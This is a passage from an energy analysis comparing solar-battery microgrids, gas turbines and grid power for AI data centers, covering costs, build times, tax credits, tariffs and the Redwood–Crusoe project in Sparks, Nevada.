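| Colorado, DC solar and batteries | 0.29 | 2 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 0.71 |
| Colorado, gas turbines | 0.17 | 4 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 1.12 |
| West Texas, DC solar and batteries | 0.27 | 2 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 0.70 |
| West Texas, grid | 0.055 | 3 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 0.73 |

In Colorado, solar power costs 12 cents more per kilowatt-hour than gas, but having it two years sooner is worth far more than that. In Newkirk and colleagues' detailed model, costs adjusted for this earlier start are about $0.73 for solar and $1.26 for gas.

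Across the continental United States, DC solar has the lowest speed-adjusted cost in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. If gas plants take three years instead of four, solar is lowest in about 55%, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%. In an earlier version of the study, *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, solar ranked first in 70–89% of locations, depending on how quickly gas plants could open.

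These percentages are shares of land area, because the study weights every hexagon on its map equally. They don't measure how often solar would rank first where developers want to build. The grid ranks first in East Texas and Georgia, where industrial power costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a connection takes about three years.

In West Texas, the grid has the lower total cost, but solar has the lower cost per kilowatt-hour. The rankings differ because both options lose the first two years of computing, and the per-kilowatt-hour formula spreads that loss over fewer kilowatt-hours for the grid-powered data center, which opens later. Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge this effect and consider it small. It makes little difference in Colorado, but it reverses the ranking in West Texas. Their grid price also leaves out new lines and substations. If those added more than about 3 cents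 per kilowatt-hour, solar would be cheaper in West Texas on both measures.

### Would the chips sit idle?

Newkirk and colleagues measure the head start as the difference between two opening dates, and a company can start counting from any date up to the earlier one. They say the method therefore doesn't assume that a company would buy 100,000 chips and store them for years, which few would do. They accept that the head start shrinks if the chips arrive after the solar microgrid is ready.

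Their reply deals with the timing of the loss but not its size. The rental price has to cover the chips, the building and the electricity as well as profit, and a company that delays buying the chips also delays most of those costs. If $1.60 of the $2.40 covers costs that can be delayed, waiting loses only 80 cents per chip-hour. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that solar and the grid break even at a median of $1.61 per chip-hour, with a range from under $1 in the sunniest regions to over $4 in the cloudiest. At 80 cents, the grid would be cheaper in most places.

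The full $2.40 is a fair measure of the loss for a company that already owns the chips and has nowhere else to run them. A company that can install them in another data center loses much less. Newkirk and colleagues consider $2.40 a minimum for firms racing to train their own models.

The $2.40 is also a May 2025 rental price for the H100, a chip that will be old by the time a microgrid started now begins operating. In the Colorado case, solar beats gas at any rental price from $1 to $4, but the comparison with the grid depends more on that price. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt-hour, so the value of an hour of waiting could rise even as H100 rents fall.

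### Can solar be ready in two years?

The 24-month estimate comes from Baranko and colleagues' off-grid proposal. Newkirk and colleagues checked it with industry experts, including a solar designer who gave a range of 16 to 24 months for large solar and battery projects. But Baranko and colleagues' own breakdown totals two to four years, with one to two years for finding land and getting permits and another one to two years for construction.

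If the Colorado solar system takes three years, its speed-adjusted cost rises from about $0.73 to $1.00. That is still less than gas that takes four years, but gas built in two years would cost $0.65. Trade restrictions could cause a longer delay. Large battery orders take about 12 months to arrive from existing suppliers, but an expert told Newkirk and colleagues that building a new supply chain would take 18 to 36 months.

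Gas may also be faster than they assume, because their model covers only turbines and omits gas engines and fuel cells, which some developers already use. Other developers have brought in mobile gas turbines to meet immediate needs, according to Morgan Lewis' *2026 US Data Centers and Energy*. Large turbines and grid connections remain slow. The law firm reports growing turbine backlogs, rising prices, and an average of around 53 months to process a grid connection.

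Higher financing costs could also narrow solar's lead. In North American Clean Energy, Baranko and McWalter call funding a hurdle because nobody had yet built off-grid solar microgrids at scale. In Colorado, raising the discount rate from 7% to 12% increases the levelized cost of DC solar by 41%, compared with 30% for gas.

### Direct-current design

Solar's 85% ranking assumes an all-DC system, which delivers about 90% of the panels' output to the computers, compared with 83% for the AC version. The all-DC system raises the panels' 1,500 volts to 20,000 to carry the power across the campus, then lowers it to 800 in the data hall and lowers it again inside the server. The AC version converts the panels' output to AC and back, and uses transformers to raise the voltage for the campus and lower it at the data hall.

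Using DC instead of AC cuts the levelized cost by an average of 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Higher efficiency accounts for about 8%, and leaving out the solar inverters and other AC equipment saves a similar amount. The rest comes from needing fewer panels and batteries. At the West Texas site, DC saves $570 million in present value. Efficiency between the battery and the computers matters most, because every kilowatt-hour lost there needs panels to generate it and a battery to store it.

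Breakers can interrupt a fault more easily in AC than in DC because AC current drops to zero 120 times a second and DC current does not. The breakers now available limit each low-voltage DC section to about 2 MW, so a 30 MW data hall needs many separate sections. Newkirk and colleagues warn that some protective equipment is not yet on the market, that the industry has no settled design standards, and that most electricians are trained in AC. Early projects may therefore get only part of the saving.

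In the Colorado case, solar is cheaper than gas even with an AC system, at a speed-adjusted cost of $0.82 compared with $1.26. Passing all the computers' power through extra conversion equipment to smooth sudden swings would add about 6% to an AC system's levelized cost.

### Land

Newkirk and colleagues assume 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels. The table applies that figure to designs for a steady 100 MW load.

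| Design | Panels (MW) | Land (acres) | Acres per MW of load | What the design achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny-day example | 360 | 1,500 | 15 | 95% of one sunny day's demand |
| S&P Global, West Texas | 430 | 1,800 | 18 | Full demand in average conditions |
| Irion and colleagues, Berkeley | 740 | 3,100 | 31 | 92% coverage over a year |
| Newkirk and colleagues, southern California | 890 | 3,700 | 37 | Full power in 99% of hours |
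| Five-day cloudy spell, one-night battery | 1,270 | 5,300 | 53 | Full power throughout the spell |

The southern California design would cover 15 square kilometers. Newkirk and colleagues assume that land costs $150,000 per square kilometer, for a total of about $2.3 million. That is less than 0.2% of the price of the panels and batteries, so land could cost many times more without changing the result.

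Finding enough land may be harder than paying for it. The site needs thousands of acres that are close together, near enough to the data center to avoid a long power line, and in a place where the authorities and neighbors will accept a solar farm. Newkirk and colleagues assume that buying land causes no delay and do not compare permitting times between places. They acknowledge that delays affecting solar more than gas could change their ranking. A year's delay would cost the owner of 100,000 chips $2.1 billion at the full rental price, about 900 times the price of the land.

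Higher coverage makes a large enough site harder to find. Going from the sunny-day example to 92% coverage in Berkeley doubles the land needed. A developer with 1,000 acres could install about 240 MW of panels. At a capacity factor of 28%, these would supply only 67% of a 100 MW load even if the site used or stored every kilowatt-hour. Wind turbines could add output on the same land, because they occupy only a small part of the ground a wind farm covers.

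### Tax credits, sourcing rules and tariffs

In the United States, solar and wind projects that started construction by July 4, 2026, have four years to begin operating and still receive federal tax credits (Marshall, 2026, *5 questions answered as solar tax credits phase out*). Projects that start later must be in service by the end of 2027. A microgrid started in December 2026 would have about 13 months, roughly half the construction time that Newkirk and colleagues assume, so its developer probably can't count on credits for panels or turbines.

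More than 200 GW of large solar projects met the July deadline for tax credits, according to the research firm Wood Mackenzie, so a data center developer might be able to take over one that still qualifies. A court struck down IRS guidance on these credits in June, but Acharya expected little effect on projects (*Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance*, 2026).

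The 2027 deadline applies only to wind and solar. Battery storage is also exempt from the stricter rules on what counts as starting construction, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Large battery projects that meet wage and training rules can generally get a credit worth 30% of their cost. For the 2,100 MWh of batteries in the southern California design, the credit would be about $176 million.

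To qualify for credits, any project started after 2025, including battery projects, must limit how much of its equipment comes from companies with ties to China and certain other countries (A&O Shearman, *Highlights of the new sections 45Y and 48E wind and solar*). The Treasury issued guidance on these limits in February 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Treasury and IRS Issue FEOC Material Assistance Guidance*), but Marshall reported in July that more detailed rules were still to come and that some large banks were reluctant to lend without them. China makes most of the world's lithium iron phosphate cells, so the battery credit may be hard to get.

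The White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives into the United States* (2026), meant to revive domestic silicon production, imposes new tariffs on solar equipment that were due to take effect on December 4, 2026. It sets a 15% tariff on cells and modules and a minimum import price of $0.38 per watt for modules, according to GHY's *Section 232 Tariff on Polysilicon and Its Derivatives* (2026). The 15% includes the ordinary import duty on products from the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, while the tariff on British products is 10%. For most other countries, the 15% is added to existing duties, as *Trump Administration Imposes Section 232 Tariffs and Minimum Import Prices on Polysilicon* explains.

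The tariffs change Newkirk and colleagues' estimates very little, because the estimates are already based on a module price of $0.40 per watt. A module imported at the minimum price would cost about $0.44 per watt after the 15% tariff. For the 890 MW design, that would add about $31 million, or 2%, to the equipment cost.

The tariffs have a larger effect on how U.S. costs compare with those abroad. SMM expects them to widen the gap between U.S. and Asian solar prices (*US Finalizes Section 232 Measures on Polysilicon*, 2026). Costs abroad can be much lower. In January 2025, the state-owned energy company Masdar announced a project in Abu Dhabi with 5,200 MW of panels and 19,000 MWh of batteries to supply a steady 1,000 MW, at a cost of about $6 billion. At Newkirk and colleagues' prices, the same equipment would cost about $10 billion. The comparison is approximate because the Abu Dhabi figure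 is an announced budget for a grid project.

### How much coverage operators will pay for

Once a site has gas generators that can carry its full load, adding solar mainly saves fuel. At the gas prices Newkirk and colleagues use, a simple turbine with 33% efficiency burns about $33 of gas per megawatt-hour in Texas, $80 in Colorado and $132 in California. Solar power used directly costs about $43 per megawatt-hour, so it saves money in Colorado and California but not in Texas.

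Solar power stored for the night costs much more. At Newkirk and colleagues' prices and a 7% discount rate, a battery that charges by day and empties every night adds about $92/MWh. Including the solar power needed to charge the battery, nighttime electricity costs about $140/MWh, or $113 with the battery tax credit. Either way, it costs more than the fuel it would replace in Texas or Colorado. In California, it would save money only with the credit.

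An operator in Colorado who wants the lowest cost would therefore stop at roughly 40% coverage, about what solar can supply without storage. Adding batteries to replace gas at night would cost about $110 per ton of CO2 avoided, or $60 with the tax credit. In Texas it would cost about $190, or $140 with the credit. Solar also protects against rising gas prices, but this may not be worth much. Newkirk and colleagues find that past price swings would usually move a gas plant's levelized cost within a band of only $5 to $24/MWh.

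AI companies can easily afford to cut emissions further. Replacing Colorado gas at night costs an extra $60/MWh, which is about 6 cents per chip-hour, or 2.5% of the rental price. But it doesn't make the chips available any sooner, so the operator needs another reason to pay for it, such as a climate target or a customer who asks for cleaner power.

For an operator who can't get gas equipment or a grid connection for several years, a solar and battery system that runs nearly all the time can pay for itself despite its high energy cost, because opening even one month earlier could be worth up to $175 million. An operator who can install gas engines within a year lacks this incentive, and is likely to stop near 40% coverage where gas is expensive and to build little or no solar at Texas gas prices.

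## What has been built and how it has performed

The best-documented solar microgrid at an AI data center is in Sparks, Nevada, on the campus of the battery recycler Redwood Materials. Redwood supplies the electricity from solar panels and used electric-car batteries. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, runs the computers in prefabricated units about the size of a shipping container. They opened the site in June 2025.

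Crusoe (2025) gives the microgrid's size as 12 MW and 63 MWh. Its 792 battery packs sit on cinder blocks under plastic sheeting, next to solar panels that lie flat on the ground (Spector, *Redwood Materials built record grid storage project using old EV batteries*). Surplus power goes to Redwood's own buildings.

The packs differ in voltage, chemistry and wear, so Redwood connects each one to a controller that charges and discharges it separately. Redwood's technology chief, Colin Campbell, told Roberts (2025) in *Can "second life" EV batteries work as grid-scale energy storage?* that testing a pack takes less than a minute and that a pack is worth installing even if it lasts only about a year. Reuse also avoids making new cells. Making a new battery of this size would emit about 3,900 tons of CO2, based on Irion and colleagues' figure of 62 kg per kilowatt-hour.

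Redwood Materials says construction took just under four months, compared with the two years that Newkirk and colleagues assume for a solar microgrid. But the project was much smaller than a 100 MW data center, and Redwood already had the land and the batteries.

### How much solar the site has

Reports disagree on the solar capacity. Data Center Frontier's *Redwood and Crusoe Power AI with Circular Energy* (2025) gives 12 MW, and Roberts gives 20 MW. Crusoe's own account, *Powering AI's future* (Cavness, 2025), gives only the area, 20 acres. The 12 MW may instead be the battery's power rating, as ESS News' *Second-life EV batteries get tick from US data center operator* reports. At that rating, the battery could run at full power for a little over five hours.

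The site's area is a better guide to the array's capacity. At Newkirk and colleagues' 4.17 acres per megawatt, 20 acres would hold only about 5 MW. However, Erthos, the solar company that supplied the panels at Sparks, uses a flat layout that needs much less land. Erthos (2025) quotes 1.4 acres per megawatt, so the site could hold about 14 MW. A 14 MW array feeding 12 MW of inverters would fit both the 12 MW figure and the site's area. A 20 MW array would need panels packed 40% more densely than Erthos quotes, so Roberts may have confused megawatts with acres.

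Flat panels in Nevada might average 18% of their maximum output over a year, slightly less than the 20% in Ember's Las Vegas example. At that rate, 12 to 14 MW of panels would average 2.2 to 2.5 MW.

The load is also uncertain. Latitude Media reported two computing units and 1 MW at the opening. Energy Connects' *Crusoe, Redwood Partner on Data Center Powered by Used Batteries* (2025) reported 2,000 chips, which would use about 2 MW at Newkirk and colleagues' rate of roughly 1 kW per chip. Crusoe (2026) refers to four original units, and its figures for the later expansion imply they draw about 3 MW. The table compares these loads with the planned 20 MW.

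| Load | Panels per MW of load (MW) | Storage per MW of load (MWh) | Yearly solar output as a share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW (two units) | 12–14 | 63 | 216–252% |
| 3 MW (four units) | 4.0–4.7 | 21 | 72–84% |
| 20 MW (24 units) | 0.6–0.7 | 3 | 11–13% |

The microgrid could probably cover nearly all of a 1 MW load. At that load, the site has more panels and storage per megawatt than Newkirk and colleagues' southern California design, which delivers full power in 99% of hours with 8.9 MW of panels and 21 MWh of storage. Their panels track the sun, so the difference in solar output is smaller than the difference in capacity.

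The array could not do the same for 3 MW. Its output would fall short over the full year, and the shortfall would be much larger in winter. At Reno's latitude, the December sun is low and the days are short, so flat panels produce only about a third as much as in June. The array would average a little over 1 MW in December.

### From 4 units to 24

In March 2026, Crusoe announced another 20 units at Sparks without giving a completion date. Redwood's founder, JB Straubel, said the expansion would use "the same energy infrastructure". According to Fast Company Middle East's *Fast, modular, and solar-powered*, Redwood deliberately built a large solar array and probably won't need to add panels, because the new units will use all the solar power.

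The announcement gives the expanded project's size as 20 MW, which ESS News interprets as the computers' demand. That fits Crusoe's statement that computing capacity will grow nearly sevenfold, from about 3 MW. The figure could also be the original 12 MW plus the additional 8 MW that, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Crusoe makes big battery buys for its data centers*, Redwood will supply from used batteries. However, extra batteries would conflict with Straubel's statement and would not generate any electricity.

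If the computers use 20 MW around the clock, the existing panels can cover 11–13% of their demand. If the computers average 70% of that load, the share rises to 15–18%. Either way, the panels' maximum output would not exceed the computers' demand, leaving little or no surplus to store. The battery would have to charge mostly from the grid, and at 12 MW it could not run all the computers by itself.

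The grid would then be the main source of power, although Crusoe calls it a backup. At full load, the data center would buy about 155,000 MWh a year, causing roughly 54,000 tons of CO2 emissions if the grid emits 350 g per kWh. Its emissions would be only 11–13% lower than if it bought all its power from the same grid, assuming the power it still buys is no more carbon-intensive than the grid's average.

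Even that small cut overstates the benefit of the expansion. With a 1 MW load, more than half of the solar output is surplus that can supply Redwood's buildings. If the new computers use that surplus, Redwood has to buy more power from the grid for its buildings.

Matching the 92% coverage of Irion and colleagues' all-solar Berkeley design would take about 150 MW of panels and 460 MWh of storage. Even at Erthos' density, the panels would cover about 210 acres, roughly twice the 100 acres Data Center Frontier reports for Redwood's whole campus.

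### What 99.2% availability measures

Crusoe reports that the microgrid achieved 99.2% "operational availability" over seven months, which means it was unavailable for about 41 hours. Crusoe's cloud service maintained 99.9% uptime by using the grid as backup, so its customers would have lost about five hours of service.

*Battery Recycler Redwood Materials Has A New Business* (2025), an extract from a Fast Company article, describes the site as a data center that runs fully off the grid with no external backup. But by March 2026, Crusoe was openly relying on the grid to reach its uptime target.

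In *Crusoe taps not one but two novel battery technologies for AI buildout*, Spector treats the 99.2% figure as what a microgrid achieved on solar power alone. If the microgrid served its full load 99.2% of the time without imports, its renewable coverage was at least that high. This would match Newkirk and colleagues' simulations well, provided the load was close to 1 MW.

Crusoe doesn't define availability, though, and a microgrid can be available while it imports most of its electricity. If the expanded site bought 88% of its power from the grid and never had an outage, it would have 100% uptime but emit almost as much as an ordinary data center.

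Coverage over the first seven months could therefore have ranged from about 70%, with four units at full load, to 99%, with a load near 1 MW. If the remaining power was 1.3 times as carbon-intensive as the grid average, as in Irion and colleagues' Houston results, the cut in emissions was about 60% to 99%. The lower end is within the 50–80% range that the Rutgers students gave, but these are estimates based on equipment size.

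Meter readings could show how much Crusoe and Redwood's microgrid cuts emissions, but the companies' announcements omit the electricity the panels produced, the electricity the site imported and the resulting CO2. No operator appears to have published measured hourly emissions from a renewable microgrid at an AI data center. The percentage cuts published so far come from simulations and calculations.

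### Other projects with solar or wind

Some smaller companies are trying similar designs. Voxel Energy, a startup that plans to run AI chips on solar panels and batteries, says its prototype is already powering computers off the grid. It has thousands of acres under contract and plans to include backup generators. It doesn't give the prototype's load or outage record.

Soluna builds data centers next to wind, solar and hydropower plants to use electricity that the plants would otherwise waste. It has energized the 48 MW second phase of Project Dorothy in West Texas. The company serves Bitcoin mining as well as AI, and mining is much easier to pause than a customer's AI service.

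Google has backed the idea on a larger scale. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with the developer Intersect Power and the investor TPG Rise Climate to build data centers beside new wind, solar and battery plants. A year later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect, which was then working on a first shared site in Haskell County, Texas.

Google's planned data center in Minnesota, by contrast, will use 200 MW of solar power through the public grid, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*. Form Energy will supply 30,000 MWh of iron-air batteries for the project. Neither the solar power nor the batteries count as renewable coverage.

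In June 2025, Redwood had more than 1,000 MWh of storage in its pipeline and was designing larger systems, of over 100 MW, according to Latitude Media. It has since passed fire safety tests by UL Solutions, a product testing company. Spector reports that this clears the way for installations beyond Redwood's own campus.

### Most on-site power runs on gas

Solar microgrids are a very small part of the on-site power at data centers. *Bypassing the Grid* (Thomas), a review of permits, company filings and satellite images by the research firm Cleanview, covers roughly 90,000 MW planned at 59 U.S. sites, but little of that capacity exists yet.

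| Status of the power equipment, mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity (MW) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 | 2.2% |

All four operating projects burn gas. Elon Musk's company xAI has 1,498 MW of turbines at its two Colossus data centers near Memphis. Crusoe has 360 MW at Abilene, Texas, where it is building a campus for OpenAI, and the data center company Vantage has 132 MW in Sterling, Virginia. The four total 1,990 MW, more than 600 times the 3 MW load at Sparks, which isn't among them.

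BloombergNEF, an energy research group, gives a similar figure for operating capacity but a larger one for planned capacity. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that data centers worldwide had 2,000 MW of on-site gas generation operating in March and about 114,000 MW planned across 115 projects. Almost 90% of those projects are in the United States.

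BloombergNEF counts 7,500 MW as under construction, while Thomas's table has only about 1,100 MW. Thomas separately lists around 7,800 MW at sites where work on the data center has begun, even if the generators haven't arrived. BloombergNEF may be using a similarly broad definition.

Cleanview's earlier count, from February 2026, covered 46 data centers and 56,000 MW. Nearly 75% of the planned equipment was gas-fired, according to Axios' *The AI boom is making natural gas great again*. Cleanview described the equipment due in 2026 and 2027 as almost entirely gas-fired.

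Gas's share looks higher still among equipment that developers have permitted or installed. In Thomas's mid-2026 review, five manufacturers account for 94% of that capacity, and all five supply gas engines, gas turbines or fuel cells that run on natural gas. The review may overstate gas's share because Thomas relied partly on air pollution permits, which solar panels don't need. But he also used satellite images, which would show a large solar farm.

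Many of the gas sites have large batteries. At Bowling Green, Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building a 350 MW gas plant for Meta with 678 MWh of storage, which could run the data center for less than two hours. Thomas finds that developers use such batteries mainly to absorb sudden changes in the computers' power demand. These sites have most of the parts of a microgrid but no renewable coverage.

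### Renewables promised for later

Some developers say they will add clean power after the gas plants are running. The developers of Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus for Oracle and OpenAI, have committed to 500 MW of renewables by 2028 and another 500 MW by 2032. If the full 1,000 MW were solar with a capacity factor of 28%, it would average 280 MW, about 11% of the 2,450 MW of fuel cells planned for the site.

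Fermi America's drawings of Project Matador in Texas show wind turbines, solar panels and batteries, and the company also plans four nuclear reactors. But Thomas found no agreements with wind or solar developers, and the first 2,000 MW is all gas. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* adds that, according to satellite images, Fermi has done no noticeable construction for months, because it has no tenant and can't raise the money without one.

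Crusoe has invested far more in gas than in solar microgrids. Latitude Media reports that it has lined up 5,000 MW of gas turbines, 250 times the planned size of the Sparks data center. Co-founder Cully Cavness said that emissions and permits are a "huge issue" and that the company wants to reduce its emissions over the longer term, with batteries as one of several options.

### Outages and blocked projects

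In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline that would have supplied gas to Project Jupiter's on-site fuel cells. Axios reports that the decision could contribute to a delay of years.

A week later, the gas turbines at a smaller off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours. The site ran on diesel generators while smoke from Canadian wildfires was already polluting the air, and neighbors complained of burning lungs and noise. Axios doesn't name the site, but Vantage's data center in Sterling is the only operating Virginia project in Thomas's count, and it has run entirely on its own gas turbines since September 2025.

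The diesel kept the power on, so the incident might not appear in an uptime record. It mainly harmed local air quality and had little effect on the climate. At a 100 MW data center, a day on diesel instead of simple-cycle gas turbines adds about 360 tons of CO2, less than 0.1% of the site's yearly emissions.

The Abilene campus reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Christian Okoye of the risk analysis firm Occam Edge told Axios that power engineers doubt off-grid data centers will meet their reliability targets, and that investors have little information about how well these sites perform. His firm tracks only 12 projects that will rely mainly on on-site power, with 10,600 MW of announced capacity. Many of the others in Cleanview's count may therefore use their generators to supplement the grid or to supply power until they are connected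 to it.

Colossus 1 started on mobile gas turbines and now has a grid connection. Meta plans to run its data center in El Paso, Texas, on 366 MW of gas generators for five years and may then connect them to the local grid.

Thomas expects 2,800 to 3,200 MW of on-site generation to be running by the end of 2026. For the end of 2027, he estimates between 5,000 MW, if permits and construction are delayed, and 13,000 MW, if every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule.

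Delays to gas projects could create opportunities for solar developers, since a solar microgrid without gas backup needs no pipeline. In *Building clean power for data centers in a gas-obsessed market*, Allsup (2026) reported in September that renewable energy developers see the market slowly starting to favor them again.
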